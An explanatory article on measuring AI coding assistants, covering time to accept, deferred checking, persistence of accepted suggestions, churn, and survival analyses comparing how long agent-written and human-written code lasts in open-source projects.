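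Accepting several short suggestions in a row causes the opposite error. Suppose a tool offers a three-line block one line at a time. The developer accepts the lines after 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 seconds, then spends nine seconds reading all three together. The average logged time to accept is 0.6 seconds, but the developer spends 10.8 seconds on the block, or 3.6 seconds a line.

Copilot's stored edits encourage this kind of sequence, since each one appears after a deliberate delay of only 200 milliseconds. Microsoft tried removing the delay and found no significant improvement in acceptances or retained code, so it kept the delay to avoid interrupting people's typing. A developer who has just accepted a new name for a parameter can probably predict the next edit and may need only a glance to confirm it. A developer who accepts an edit very quickly may therefore still have checked it.

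### What 21 programmers said they were doing

*Reading Between the Lines*, the founding study of these intervals by Mozannar and colleagues, divides a coding session into the stretches between log entries. Some stretches run from the appearance of a suggestion to the programmer's response, and the others run from that response to the next suggestion. Researchers who use time to accept assume that programmers check suggestions during the first kind of stretch. The 21 programmers' labels test that assumption.

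The participants came from the researchers' own organisation and ranged from graduate interns to senior engineers. Eleven had never used Copilot. Each person had up to 20 minutes for a task such as writing tests or building a simple classifier, and took about 12 minutes on average. Immediately afterwards, participants labelled each stretch of their recording with one of 12 activities. These included checking a suggestion, waiting for one, thinking about other code to write, and not thinking about the code at all, for example when away from the keyboard.

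The participants accepted 34.0% of the 1,024 suggestions Copilot showed, with individual rates from 14.3% to 60.7%. Checking suggestions took up the most session time, 22.4% on average, followed by writing new functionality at 14.1%. Waiting for suggestions took 4.2%. The 22.4% includes checking after acceptance, so adding up times to accept would not give the same figure.

The labels also show that time on screen is only loosely related to reading. This table gives the share of suggestions participants accepted, by what they were doing while the suggestion was visible.

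| Activity while the suggestion was on screen | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Putting off checking until later | 98% |
| Checking the suggestion | 80% |
| Thinking about new code to write | 12% |
| Writing new functionality | 7% |

When a long dwell time ends in rejection, the log doesn't show whether the programmer read the suggestion carefully and disliked it or ignored it while planning something else.

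The labels have their own weaknesses. Participants gave each stretch a single label, usually for the activity that took the most time, and typing took precedence over thinking. A stretch in which someone checked a suggestion and then wrote new code was labeled as writing, so the study may undercount checking. For 6.5% of session time, participants said they didn't know what they had been doing, mostly because the video was unclear. Nearly all of them worked in Python, on small tasks that the researchers had chosen. Still, participants can say what they were thinking better than an analyst can, and they did so within minutes.

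### Deferred checking

Participants used the label for deferred checking (accepting a suggestion first and examining it later) 61 times. If each label refers to a different suggestion, that is about one in six accepted suggestions.

Mozannar and colleagues give two practical reasons for the habit. Ghost text is a uniform grey, and some programmers accept it so that the editor will apply syntax colouring, which makes the code easier to read. Others accept a suggestion to see what Copilot will propose next. In the study's example, Copilot writes a class for logistic regression one line at a time, and an early line calls a method named `cost()` that does not exist yet. The programmer can't judge that line until Copilot proposes the method, which it does only if the programmer keeps accepting suggestions.

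de Moor and colleagues suggest a further reason. Programmers sometimes know what they want to write and sometimes use the tool to explore, and switching between the two takes mental effort. They often respond by accepting the code and postponing the check.

Suggestions averaged 76 characters when participants deferred checking and 69 when they checked first. The difference was not statistically significant, although the researchers had expected length to matter.

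Participants later edited an accepted suggestion with probability 0.53 if they had deferred checking it, and 0.18 if they had checked it before accepting. Checking first may lead people to reject code that would need changes. Alternatively, people may defer checking when a suggestion is visibly incomplete and will need editing regardless. The study cannot separate these explanations, so the difference does not show that deferring causes more edits.

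In 53.2% of deferrals, the programmer checked the suggestion immediately afterwards. The others may have returned to it later or not at all. Participants also went back to 19% of the suggestions they had already considered before accepting. The researchers added this later checking to the time before acceptance:

| Before accepting, the programmer had | Average time before acceptance | Average including later checking |
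|---|---|---|
| Deferred checking | 3.25 seconds | 15.21 seconds |
| Considered the suggestion | 3.96 seconds | 7.03 seconds |

The two groups differ by 0.7 seconds on the usual measure, and the deferred suggestions seem to have received slightly less attention. When later checking is included, they received about twice as much. A few very long checks raise the average for deferred suggestions, but their median also rose, from 1.99 to 6.48 seconds.

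The second checks must also have been long. Programmers checked only 19% of the suggestions they had already considered a second time, yet the average time across all those suggestions rose by 3.07 seconds. Each second check therefore took about 16 seconds on average (3.07 ÷ 0.19), four times as long as the average first look.

In this study, leaving out the time spent waiting for the model distorted the measure far less than leaving out later checking. Including the wait raised the average across accepted and rejected suggestions from 6.11 to 6.51 seconds, although programmers who noticed themselves waiting lost about 2.5 seconds each time.

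Mozannar and colleagues conclude that time to accept should include the time spent checking a suggestion after accepting it. They also argue that deferring this check inflates acceptance rates, because some of those acceptances are provisional, and recommend measuring how much accepted code remains after a period such as ten minutes.

### Blind dismissals

Developers reject some suggestions too quickly to have judged them. A suggestion appears when the developer is already about to press the next key, and that keystroke dismisses it. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* calls these "blind rejections" and counts any rejection within 0.3 seconds as one. The researchers based this threshold on their pilot studies and report no gaze data to support it.

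To fix this, the researchers made the tool wait until the developer had probably stopped typing. They estimated the usual gaps between keystrokes from typing speed and chose a delay longer than about 97% of them. The delay was 1.1 seconds for writing code and 1.3 seconds for debugging, when people type more slowly. The final version of the tool shortened the delay by up to 0.3 seconds if the developer had accepted many suggestions in the previous minute, and lengthened it by up to 0.3 seconds if they had accepted few.

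| Version | Rejections within 0.3 seconds | All rejections | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 453 | 5,193 | 8.7% |
| Fixed delay | 13 | 1,036 | 1.3% |
| Adaptive delay | 3 | 840 | 0.36% |

The paper's abstract reports a fall from 8.3% to 0.36%, but the first figure is a percentage of all suggestions and the second is a percentage of rejections. The fall is large on either basis, as expected when the delay is longer than most typing pauses. The data come from only nine regular users, and the last row is based on three events.

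Blind dismissals account for little of the reported increase in acceptance. Excluding all 453 would raise the acceptance rate in the condition without a delay only from 4.9% to 5.3%, far short of the 15.4% with a fixed delay. If better timing caused most of the improvement, most badly timed suggestions stayed on screen longer than 0.3 seconds before developers rejected them.

### A longer wait is not a longer look

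*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* reports that accepted suggestions usually have longer wait times than rejected ones. The study measured generation time, from the request for a suggestion until the tool had displayed it in full, which is about when time to accept begins. The longer waits therefore don't show that developers take more time over code they accept.

The generation times were also averages over the previous seven days for a developer or a project. Developers whose recent suggestions had been slow to generate tended to accept more, but the researchers found no significant difference in generation time between individual suggestions that were accepted and those that were rejected.

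The researchers think the model may produce better code when it has more time. Length could also explain the pattern, because accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had recently received longer ones, and longer text takes more time to generate. Developers who accepted more suggestions also had longer gaps between requests, possibly because the tool interrupted them less. The study did not test how long developers took to decide.

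### What a time threshold can screen out

A minimum display time can filter out suggestions that were shown too briefly to be read. Su and colleagues put ordinary silent reading of English at 200 to 340 milliseconds per word. At that speed, a person can read about one word in 300 milliseconds, and two to four in the 750 milliseconds that Meta requires before counting a suggestion as shown. But programmers don't read code word by word. Someone who already has the next line in mind only needs to see that the suggestion matches, so a minimum display time is safer for discarding rejections than for judging an acceptance careless.

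An upper limit on the time between seeing a suggestion and accepting it can remove coffee breaks. Any such limit will also remove some cases in which a developer spent a long time on a difficult suggestion, because both look the same in the log.

No threshold for time on screen can reliably separate suggestions that programmers checked before accepting from those they deferred checking until afterward. In the 21-programmer study, the median deferred suggestion was on screen for 1.99 seconds before acceptance, so a rule that counted anything over two seconds as checked would have misclassified about half of the deferred suggestions. Adjusting for suggestion length would help only a little, since suggestions in both groups were about equally long.

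Developers do much of their checking after accepting a suggestion, so analysts could also look for pauses then. But Copilot offers more code when a developer pauses. If a new suggestion appears while the developer is still reading the last one, the rest of that reading time is logged under the new suggestion, which the developer may not have looked at yet.

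## How much accepted code is still there minutes later

Developers often check a suggestion after accepting it, and persistence measures capture some of what they then change or delete. Ziegler and colleagues included these measures in GitHub's 2022 study because a wrong suggestion can waste a developer's time both in reading it and in going back to delete it.

### Following a suggestion through the file

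Accepted code can move as the developer edits the rest of the file. If a developer accepts a suggestion on line 40 and then adds three lines at the top of the file, the suggestion moves to line 43. A tool that checked line 40 would find different code there.

VS Code's public source code contains a solution. Microsoft's *Moves ARC telemetry tracking to core*, a change to that source code, follows an accepted suggestion in four steps:

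1. When the developer accepts, the editor marks the inserted text.
2. After every later change to the file, the editor recalculates where the marked text is. Typing above it moves it down. Typing in the middle splits it in two, and the new text between the halves stays unmarked. Deleting or overwriting part of it makes it shorter.
3. After 30, 120, 300, 600 and 900 seconds, the editor counts the marked characters that remain.
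4. It reports each count together with the original number of characters.

The method treats every later change alike, so an automatic formatter that replaces single quotes with double quotes lowers the count just as a person would. If a developer cuts an accepted function and pastes it further down, the count drops to zero because the pasted text is unmarked.

Switching to another branch, a parallel version of the project, can replace much of the file at once. The editor records whether this happened, and according to a comment in the code, those results should be ignored. The editor also cancels any remaining checks when it unloads the file, so the ten-minute results leave out files that developers finished with sooner. Code in those files may well have changed less.

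### Exact and approximate persistence

Ziegler and colleagues measured persistence in two ways. Exact persistence is the share of accepted suggestions that are still in the file, character for character. Approximate persistence also includes suggestions that are "mostly unchanged", meaning that the edit distance between the old and new text is under 33% of the text's length. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The researchers added the looser measure because a long suggestion that needs a few edits can still be useful.

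| Time after acceptance | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

After ten minutes, the average user had left 46% of accepted suggestions unchanged, lightly edited another 30%, and deleted or heavily changed the remaining 24%. These figures are averages of each user's own rate.

Users changed 36% of accepted suggestions within 30 seconds, and only another 18% over the next nine and a half minutes. Between the fifth and tenth minutes, exact persistence fell by five percentage points and approximate persistence by one, so the later edits seem to have been mostly small.

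On average, users accepted 26% of the suggestions they were shown. Ten minutes after acceptance, 20% of all suggestions shown were still in the file mostly unchanged, and 12% were there exactly as written. A vendor that counted only suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes would report less than half the usual acceptance rate.

### What the edit distance misses

Suppose a developer accepts the line `for i in range(10):` and changes it to `for i in range(n):`. Replacing `1` with `n` and deleting `0` makes two edits in a line of 19 characters, or about 11%, so the line is mostly unchanged.

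Edit distance doesn't reflect how much an edit matters. In JavaScript, changing `return a - b;` to `return a + b;` could fix a function that has been giving customers the wrong totals. Deleting the semicolon from the same line usually has no effect on the program. Each change is one edit in 13 characters, about 8%, and leaves the line mostly unchanged.

A cosmetic edit can even score as a bigger change than a bug fix. Renaming `x` to `count` turns `x = x + 1` into `count = count + 1`. The program does the same thing as before, but the rename takes ten single-character edits to a nine-character line, so the line no longer counts as mostly unchanged.

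The threshold is also stricter for short suggestions. A 53-character suggestion, about the average length in GitHub's study, can have 17 single-character edits and stay under 33%, while a six-character suggestion can have only one.

### Accepted and retained characters

The VS Code tracker counts accepted and retained characters, a measure GitHub now also uses in A/B tests of new models. Unlike exact persistence, it gives partial credit for suggestions that the developer has edited. In the `range(10)` example, 17 of the 19 characters remain, and the new `n` doesn't count because the developer typed it.

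The measure can disagree with the edit distance, as these examples show.

| Accepted line | After the edit | Edit distance | Characters retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| `for i in range(10):` | `for i in range(n):` | 2 edits, 11% | 17 of 19 |
| `return a - b;` | `return a + b;` | 1 edit, 8% | 12 of 13 |
| `x = x + 1` | `count = count + 1` | 10 edits, 111% | 7 of 9 |
| `if ok:` | `if not ok:` | 4 edits, 67% | 6 of 6 |

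In the last row, the developer reversed the meaning of the line but kept every character of the suggestion. Insertions never lower the number of retained characters, however much they change what the code does.

Vendors can report retained characters as a total or as a share of what developers accepted, and a model can score higher on one measure and lower on the other. Suppose developers accept 500 characters from one model and keep 450, then accept 800 from another and keep 480. The second model has the higher total but the lower share (60% compared with 90%), and developers had to remove 320 characters instead of 50. Whether the second model saved them more time depends on how long the cleanup took.

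GitHub's 20% rise in accepted and retained characters came with a 12% rise in the acceptance rate. If developers saw the same number of suggestions, retained characters per accepted suggestion rose by only about 7% (1.20 ÷ 1.12). GitHub describes the improvement as more of each suggestion staying in the "final code", but longer suggestions would also raise the total. The code may not be final either, since VS Code's tracker stops after 15 minutes.

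GitHub's lines-of-code reports for companies that use Copilot don't include this measure. They list the number of lines Copilot suggested, added and deleted. The deleted lines are those Copilot itself removed, so subtracting them from the added lines would not show how much of Copilot's code developers kept.

For edits made through chat and agents, companies can export two survival scores from VS Code, each between 0 and 1: a "4-gram text similarity" score and a "no-revert" score. VS Code doesn't give formulas for them. A 4-gram is a run of four consecutive units, such as characters, and scores of this kind usually depend on how many runs two texts share. If the units are characters, `for i in range(10):` contains 16 such runs, and 12 of them remain after `10` is changed to `n`, which would give a score of about 0.75, compared with 0.89 for the share of characters retained. The no-revert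 score presumably falls when a developer restores the text that was there before.

### A stricter rule for acceptance

A definition of acceptance can also include persistence. In *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024) studied Lightspeed, an assistant from Red Hat and IBM. Ansible is a language that administrators use to automate work such as configuring servers. The user describes a task in plain English, and Lightspeed suggests about six lines of code on average. The code starts with the name of a module, the component that carries out the task, and then lists the module's settings.

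The researchers count a suggestion as strongly accepted if the user accepts it, doesn't delete it, edits less than half of it and keeps the module name. They include the last condition because the settings depend on the module, so a wrong module probably makes the rest wrong too.

The data cover 13 months and 3,910 people who used the tool on at least two days. These users accepted 40,938 of 62,099 suggestions, or 65.9%.

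| What users did after accepting | Suggestions | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Left it unedited | 24,811 | 60.6% |
| Edited less than half | 5,672 | 13.9% |
| Edited less than half but changed the module name | 306 | 0.7% |
| Edited half or more | 2,713 | 6.6% |
| Deleted it | 7,436 | 18.2% |

Only the first two rows meet the stricter rule, and together they make up 49.1% of all suggestions. Deletions account for about 70% of the drop from 65.9%, and heavy edits for most of the rest.

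Sahoo and colleagues can't tell why users deleted so many suggestions. Some may have accepted the grey text only to read it more easily, as in the study by Mozannar and colleagues. Others may have been trying out different descriptions and discarding the results.

The stricter rule also counts some accepted suggestions as rejections. Lightspeed always writes a module's full name, such as `ansible.builtin.debug`, and some users shorten it to `debug`. Both names refer to the same module, but the rule treats the change as a rejection. The researchers found 346 such edits. Counting them all as acceptances would raise the overall rate by only about half a percentage point, but they could matter much more for an individual user who always shortens the names.

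About 74% of accepted Lightspeed suggestions passed the test, close to the 76% of Copilot suggestions that were mostly unchanged after ten minutes. The similarity doesn't mean much because the two measures differ. GitHub allows edits to 33% of a suggestion, while Sahoo and colleagues allow edits to just under half. They also compare the text line by line with a later record of the document, apparently without a fixed delay.

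### What an early edit can mean

Imagine that a developer accepts `users = get_users(limit=10)` and changes it within a minute. The edit could be:

- a repair, because the page should list every user and the limit hides most of them;
- an adaptation, because the developer needed a line of this form and always intended to fill in the number;
- a rename, because the rest of the file says `customers`;
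- a change of plan, because the developer remembers that another function already loads the list and deletes the line.

Of the four cases, only the repair clearly counts against the suggestion, but all four lower exact persistence. The change of plan lowers persistence on every measure, even though the suggested line may have been correct.

Users seem to adapt suggestions often. When Lightspeed users made minor edits, most changed only values, such as variable names, numbers and strings. Lightspeed could hardly have predicted many of these from a short description. In other cases, the suggested task was useful but incomplete, and users put it inside a larger structure, for example to run it in a loop.

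Ziegler and colleagues found that persistence was less closely related than acceptance to how productive users felt. They had expected edits to signal wasted effort, but they too concluded that a suggestion the developer can tinker with may be more useful than a correct but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes.

An early edit is a fairly good sign of attention. A person who changes `10` to `n` has almost certainly looked at that part of the line. Suppose one developer accepts ten suggestions, reads them all and fixes three, while another accepts ten and reads none. After ten minutes, exact persistence is 70% for the first developer and could be 100% for the second. From these figures, a vendor might conclude that its tool had served the second developer better.

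Low persistence isn't a measure of attention. Developers who get worse suggestions have more to fix, and a developer can read a good suggestion carefully and find nothing to change. People who defer checking also edit more often afterwards, and their edits are weak evidence of whether they checked everything else.

### What no edit can mean

The tracker gives the same result for unchanged code whether the developer has confirmed that it is correct, hasn't read it, hasn't run it yet, or has stepped away.

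Sometimes the developer fixes a problem without editing the suggestion. In the earlier example, the suggested line calls a `cost()` method that doesn't exist. If the programmer then writes that method, the suggestion works and the original line persists in full.

Some code persists because nobody has a reason to remove it. A redundant comment or a function that nothing calls may stay in the file for years without helping anyone. Persistence is most informative for code that the developer has run and would have had to fix if it were wrong. Neither GitHub's 2022 measures nor the VS Code tracker records whether the developer ran the code.

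### Short and long windows

Developers often haven't finished checking a suggestion 30 seconds after accepting it. Someone who accepts a 20-line function one line at a time might read it only at the end, after the first line's persistence has already been measured. Measuring at 30 seconds also misses mistakes that show up only when the developer runs the tests. And a short window can end partway through an edit, for instance after the developer has deleted the old value but before they have typed the new one.

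A ten-minute window allows time for these edits, but it also includes more changes unrelated to the quality of the suggestion. If the developer decides after eight minutes to split a function in two, every accepted line in it may count as changed. Ziegler and colleagues expect accepted code to become "simply part of the code" at some point, after which further changes no longer reflect on Copilot. They don't know when that happens, so they checked at several times.

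Exact persistence was 18 points lower at ten minutes than at 30 seconds, and approximate persistence was ten points lower. A vendor could therefore publish a considerably higher persistence figure by checking sooner, so such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing the delay and the rule for what counts as unchanged.

Checking the same suggestion several times is more useful than checking it once. If a line changes within 30 seconds, then stays the same for ten minutes, the developer probably adapted it and moved on. If it stays the same for five minutes, then disappears, a failed test or a change of plan is more likely. These are guesses, but an analyst could test them against recordings of what developers were doing, as Mozannar and colleagues did for time to accept.

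A check made minutes after a suggestion is accepted can't catch a fault that appears a week later. VS Code also counts, over a longer period, how many characters in a file came from AI, the user and other sources. That count restarts after ten hours, or sooner if the developer switches branches or commits changes (saves them to the project's version history). To follow the code for longer, researchers have to use the version history, as *Will It Survive?* (2026) does for 201 open-source projects.

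## How long AI-written code survives after it is merged

A project's version history records every change made to code after it is merged, so researchers can follow the code for months or years rather than the few minutes that persistence measures cover. GitClear, a company that analyses version histories for software teams, made the best-known claim from such data, that code has become shorter-lived as AI assistants have spread.

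### What churn can show about AI

GitClear measures churn, the percentage of lines that developers revert or update less than two weeks after writing them. Harding (2024), the company's chief executive, examined 153 million lines changed from January 2020 to December 2023 and projected that churn in 2024 would be twice its 2021 level. *AI Code Churn* (Ganglani, 2026) lists churn as 3.3% in 2020, 5.5% in 2023 and a projected 7.1% in 2024.

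These totals don't separate AI-written lines from the rest, so they can't be used to tell whether AI-written lines churn more. If AI wrote a fifth of the new lines in 2023 and the other lines still churned at 3.3%, AI-written lines would have to churn at 14.3% to bring the total to 5.5%. But AI-written and other lines could also both have churned at 5.5%, for instance because teams had started to commit unfinished work earlier.

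GitClear's *2025 AI Assistant Code Quality Report* again found rising churn, along with more duplicated code. The company's next study, *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output*, uses data collected directly from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code to compare 2,172 developer-weeks with and without measurable AI use.

GitClear's *AI Research Background* reports that heavy AI users produced nine times as much churn as non-users, but also four to ten times as much durable code. Their churn per unit of durable code was therefore 0.9 to 2.25 times that of non-users. Much of the ninefold difference comes from writing more code. GitClear adds that the results partly reflect which developers use AI most. The usage data cover each developer's week as a whole, so they don't show which lines the AI wrote.

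LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (July 2026) reports on GitClear's latest study, done jointly with the toolmaker GitKraken, of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. About a quarter of the commits were AI-assisted. Duplication was up 81% from pre-AI levels, but Harding said churn, GitClear's main warning in 2024, had risen "only somewhat".

### Following each line until it changes

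A better test needs to know which lines an agent wrote and what became of each one. *Will It Survive?*, by three researchers at Concordia University in Montreal, tests what they call the disposable code hypothesis: that projects merge agents' code quickly, then modify or delete it soon afterwards. The current version of the study follows 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests added to 215 open-source repositories. It works like this:

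1. The researchers attribute each pull request to an agent or a person. They use AIDev, a public dataset that recognises agents by traces such as the account that opened the pull request, the name of the branch or a co-author line.
2. They trace every added line forwards through the project's later commits. Git, the standard version-control program, can report the last commit in which a line still exists. The next commit that touches the file counts as the one that modified or deleted the line.
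3. They stop on 31 December 2025, at least five months after every merge. A line that nobody has changed by then is "censored", which means that the researchers know only that it lasted at least that long.
4. They compare how quickly agent and human lines change within the same repository.

The main analysis leaves out third-party code and code that tools generate, because a routine rebuild can replace thousands of such lines at once.

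Censored lines need care because they have had different amounts of time to change. Suppose a study follows ten lines. Two change on day 10. Three were added late and are still unchanged at 20 days old, when the data end. Of the remaining five, one changes on day 30. Survival to day 30 would be 57% (four of seven) if the three censored lines were dropped, and 70% (seven of ten) if they were counted as survivors.

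A survival curve, which researchers usually calculate with the Kaplan–Meier method, uses each line for as long as it is under observation. At every time when lines change, the method multiplies the running total by

1 − *d* ÷ *n*

where *d* is the number of lines that change at that time and *n* is the number still unmodified and under observation just before. In the example, the estimate for day 30 is (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 1/5), or 64%.

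A hazard ratio compares the risk of change in two groups at any given moment. If 1 in 1,000 unmodified human lines changes on a certain day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means that 0.8 in 1,000 unmodified agent lines change that day. If those rates stayed constant, 16.5% of the human lines and 13.4% of the agent lines would have changed after 180 days. A ratio below 1 means that agent lines tend to last longer.

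The ratio comes from a Cox model, a form of regression for the time until an event, with a separate underlying rate of change for each repository. Without separate rates, an agent could look bad just because busy projects use it more.

### What happened to 648,959 lines

About half of the pull requests came from agents, mostly GitHub Copilot's coding agent, Devin and OpenAI's Codex, an agent that shares its name with the model behind the original Copilot. Lines written by agents did not change sooner than lines written by humans. Whether they lasted longer depends on how the researchers weight the lines.

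| Weighting | Agent lines changed | Human lines changed | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pull request counts equally | 28.0% | 34.5% | 0.83 | 0.75 to 0.93 |
| Each line counts equally | 23.4% | 30.1% | 0.91 | 0.69 to 1.20 |

The confidence interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. The second interval includes 1, so that difference is not statistically significant.

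The researchers explain the weighting with an invented repository that has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. The human code looks short-lived when counted by line, because 91% of the lines have changed (10,000 of 10,990), but stable when counted by pull request, because only 1% of the pull requests have changed.

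The real data are lopsided too. The largest human pull request adds more than 34,000 lines, and one Devin pull request contains 41.6% of all the lines Devin added. Counting lines is better for estimating how much of a team's new code will change. The researchers mainly count pull requests, which better shows what a reviewer can expect from a typical one.

Agent and human lines changed at about the same rate in the first two weeks, with a hazard ratio of 1.01, but the ratio was 0.85 from then until day 90 and 0.65 afterwards.

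Within two weeks of the merge, the same length of time GitClear uses for churn, projects changed 9.6% of human lines, 12.0% of Devin's and 8.3% of those from the other four agents (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code). The researchers call these four supervised assistants because a developer starts and reviews each task. The rates are not comparable with GitClear's 5.5%, because they count from the merge and give every pull request the same weight. They do suggest that agents' merged code was not unusually short-lived, at least in established open-source projects.

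Copilot and Codex account for the longer survival of AI-written code, with hazard ratios of 0.75 and 0.69. Cursor and Claude Code had ratios well above 1, but these come from only 44 and 31 pull requests, too few for a reliable estimate.

Some of the advantage may come from where and when projects used these agents. Adjusting for each file's age and recent changes, and for whether it contains tests, removes about a quarter of the difference. The supervised assistants' pull requests also arrived later, typically in June 2025 rather than April. Among lines that entered the same repository in the same month, the ratio for supervised assistants is 0.96 (interval 0.74 to 1.24). That comparison is imprecise because few repositories merged both kinds of code in the same month.

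### How reliable the attribution is

AIDev labels whole pull requests, and a developer can add their own commits to a pull request that an agent opened. One of the researchers therefore inspected the commits in 325 agent pull requests. The agent made every substantive change in 67.1% of them and shared the work with a person in 21.8%. A person made all the substantive changes in 6.2%, and the rest were unclear. A second rater independently labelled 100 of these pull requests and mostly agreed.

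The audit identified 16 pull requests in the survival analysis as entirely human work. Removing them changed the hazard ratio only from 0.83 to 0.84. The audit covered a sample, so other mislabelled pull requests presumably remain.

The human group also contains some AI-written code. In a follow-up by the same team, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) checked 200 human pull requests and estimated that AIDev had missed AI-generated code or descriptions in 5.5% of the group. The true share may be higher, because code that a developer accepted with Tab usually leaves no trace in the version history and so counts as human in this study. The results therefore describe pull requests from agents and don't show how long accepted completions survive.

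### Studies that reach other answers

Rahman and colleagues describe a study of code from the same agents by Popescu and colleagues (2026) that reached a different conclusion. The researchers checked whether all the lines added in each pull request's first commit remained unchanged for three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits kept all their lines more often than commits from any of the five agents, though the differences were small.

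A large commit is less likely than a small one to keep every line. If each line independently has a 1% chance of changing, a ten-line commit stays intact 90% of the time and a 100-line commit 37% of the time. The measure could therefore make agents look worse if their commits are larger. The longest window is also only three weeks, and the advantage in *Will It Survive?* appeared later than that.

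Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. They found no significant overall difference between agent and human lines (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45). For corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts), the hazard ratio was 1.49 (interval 1.05 to 2.12).

The two results are compatible because bug fixes are a small part of all changes. After 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Commits that dealt with formatting, releases or build settings partly offset this difference, since they were less likely to change agent lines than human lines.

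By the end of the study, 75.8% of agent lines and 65.6% of human lines were still unmodified. Censoring makes these raw percentages a poor comparison, because agent lines were younger on average and had had less time to change. The hazard ratio accounts for this, and also compares lines within the same repository and in similar kinds of file.

Xia and Miller found large differences between projects. Agent lines tended to change sooner, relative to human lines, in projects that merged a larger share of their pull requests without review. Each additional ten percentage points of unreviewed merges was associated with a hazard ratio about 6% higher. Review might catch bad code before it is merged, but projects that skip review may also differ in other ways. The six project characteristics in the model together explain only 6% of the variation.

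### The same lines, analysed 88 ways

These studies differed in both their projects and their counting methods. To separate the effects of the two, Rahman and colleagues reanalyzed the lines from their earlier study, varying how they tracked and weighted the lines, which files they kept, what they counted as a change, and whether they compared code within or across repositories. They ran 44 analyses for the supervised agents and 44 for Devin.

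| Agent code compared with human code | Lasts longer | No significant difference | Changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Devin | 1 | 40 | 3 |

Running many analyses produces some significant differences by chance, so the team shuffled the labels on the pull requests 500 times and repeated the analyses. Supervised agents' code lasted longer in more of the real analyses than chance would explain. The few significant results for Devin were no more frequent than with shuffled labels.

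The finding for supervised agents is fairly consistent in direction, with 42 of the 44 hazard ratios below 1. It comes mostly from Copilot, the only agent with a clear difference within repositories (hazard ratio 0.65). Whether the difference is statistically significant depends on the method.

For Devin, the result depends largely on how researchers calculate uncertainty. Lines in the same repository often change together. Deleting a 500-line module in one commit, for example, is one decision and shouldn't count as 500 independent pieces of evidence. When the team treated lines as independent, 15 of the 22 comparisons across repositories showed Devin's code changing sooner, but only three did when the team allowed for lines changing together. In one analysis, this correction widened the confidence interval from 0.88–0.91 to 0.43–1.89.

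Devin's largest pull request, in which only 4.8% of lines were later changed, strongly affects its hazard ratio across repositories. The ratio is 0.90 when each line counts equally, but rises to 1.42 when that pull request is left out. When each pull request counts equally, the ratio is 1.19 with all of them included.

None of the 22 comparisons within repositories showed a significant difference for Devin. But only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code, so the main comparison could reliably detect only a ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13. Devin's code might well change somewhat earlier or later than human code, but the study had too few repositories to reliably detect a difference of that size.

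Two of the choices the team tested seem to be plain mistakes. One is to track a line by its number, which changes when someone inserts code above it. In a hand check of 299 lines, only about 36% of the changes this method reported were real, compared with 99% for a method that tracks the line itself.

The other mistake is to include third-party and generated code in the analysis. With those files included, 46.5% of human-written lines changed, compared with 25.0% without them. Most of the extra lines came from a single file in a human pull request. Including these files made agent code look far more durable, with hazard ratios below 0.4 instead of about 0.9.

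The team also applied the designs of five published studies to its own data. Using an approach like Popescu and colleagues', it found that 91.7% of human-written lines were unmodified after three weeks. Among the agents, the share ranged from 77.2% for Cursor to 96.1% for Copilot, with Claude Code at 81.8%. When the team compared code within the same repository, only Copilot's differed significantly from human developers' code, and it lasted longer. Much of the apparent gap between agents may therefore come from the projects that use them.

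The finding that agent code needs more corrective changes is less certain because it depends on how researchers identify commits that fix defects. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, they got a hazard ratio of 0.68 using keywords in commit messages and 1.37 using language models to classify each commit. Neither ratio was statistically significant.

The language models agreed with human labels much better than the keywords did, which makes the 1.37 more credible, and it is fairly close to the original 1.49. Xia and Miller also didn't rely on keywords alone. They used a language model for unclear cases, and their labels matched a human's almost perfectly on 100 commits. It therefore remains plausible that agent code gets more bug fixes, and a study with a different design supports this. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues (2026), as described by Rahman and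 colleagues, searched 218 repositories for later pull requests that contained a verified fix to the same file, though not necessarily the same lines. *Will It Survive?* reports that such a fix followed within 30 days for 3.68% of agent pull requests and 2.34% of human ones.

Even a well-measured average may differ widely from the figure for a particular project. In one repository in the re-analysis, developers had changed 17% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93% of those written by humans. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%, though the agents had written only 30 lines there.

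All the pull requests in the re-analysis also predate August 2025. Coding agents have changed a lot since then, so the ranking of individual agents is probably out of date.

### What ends a line's life

Most of these hazard ratios are calculated by counting any change to a line as the end of its life. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, shows how much that choice affects the results. The study covers 32.5 million lines added to 120 TypeScript projects and does not separate AI-written lines from human-written ones.

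When a developer renames the variable `cnt` to `count` or moves a function to another file, a simple comparison of the two versions shows the old lines as deleted and the new ones as added. The median lifespan of a line is 1.3 years if these changes count as deletions, and 3.0 years if the researcher tracks lines through moves and rewrites until someone actually deletes them.

Gurov found 8.3 million lines that seemed to have been deleted but were still present in a new place or a new form. Counting them as deletions would add three false deletions for every four real ones. Excluding them gives a longer estimate of survival, which may be somewhat too high because hand checks suggest that the matching program detects only about three in four real deletions.

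This table shows the first thing that happened to each line in a sample of about two million.

| First event | Share of lines |
|---|---|
| Deleted together with its file | 15.3% |
| Deleted in a commit that removed more than 20 lines of the file | 10.3% |
| Deleted in a smaller edit | 8.2% |
| Rewritten in a smaller edit | 12.3% |
| Rewritten in a larger edit | 5.0% |
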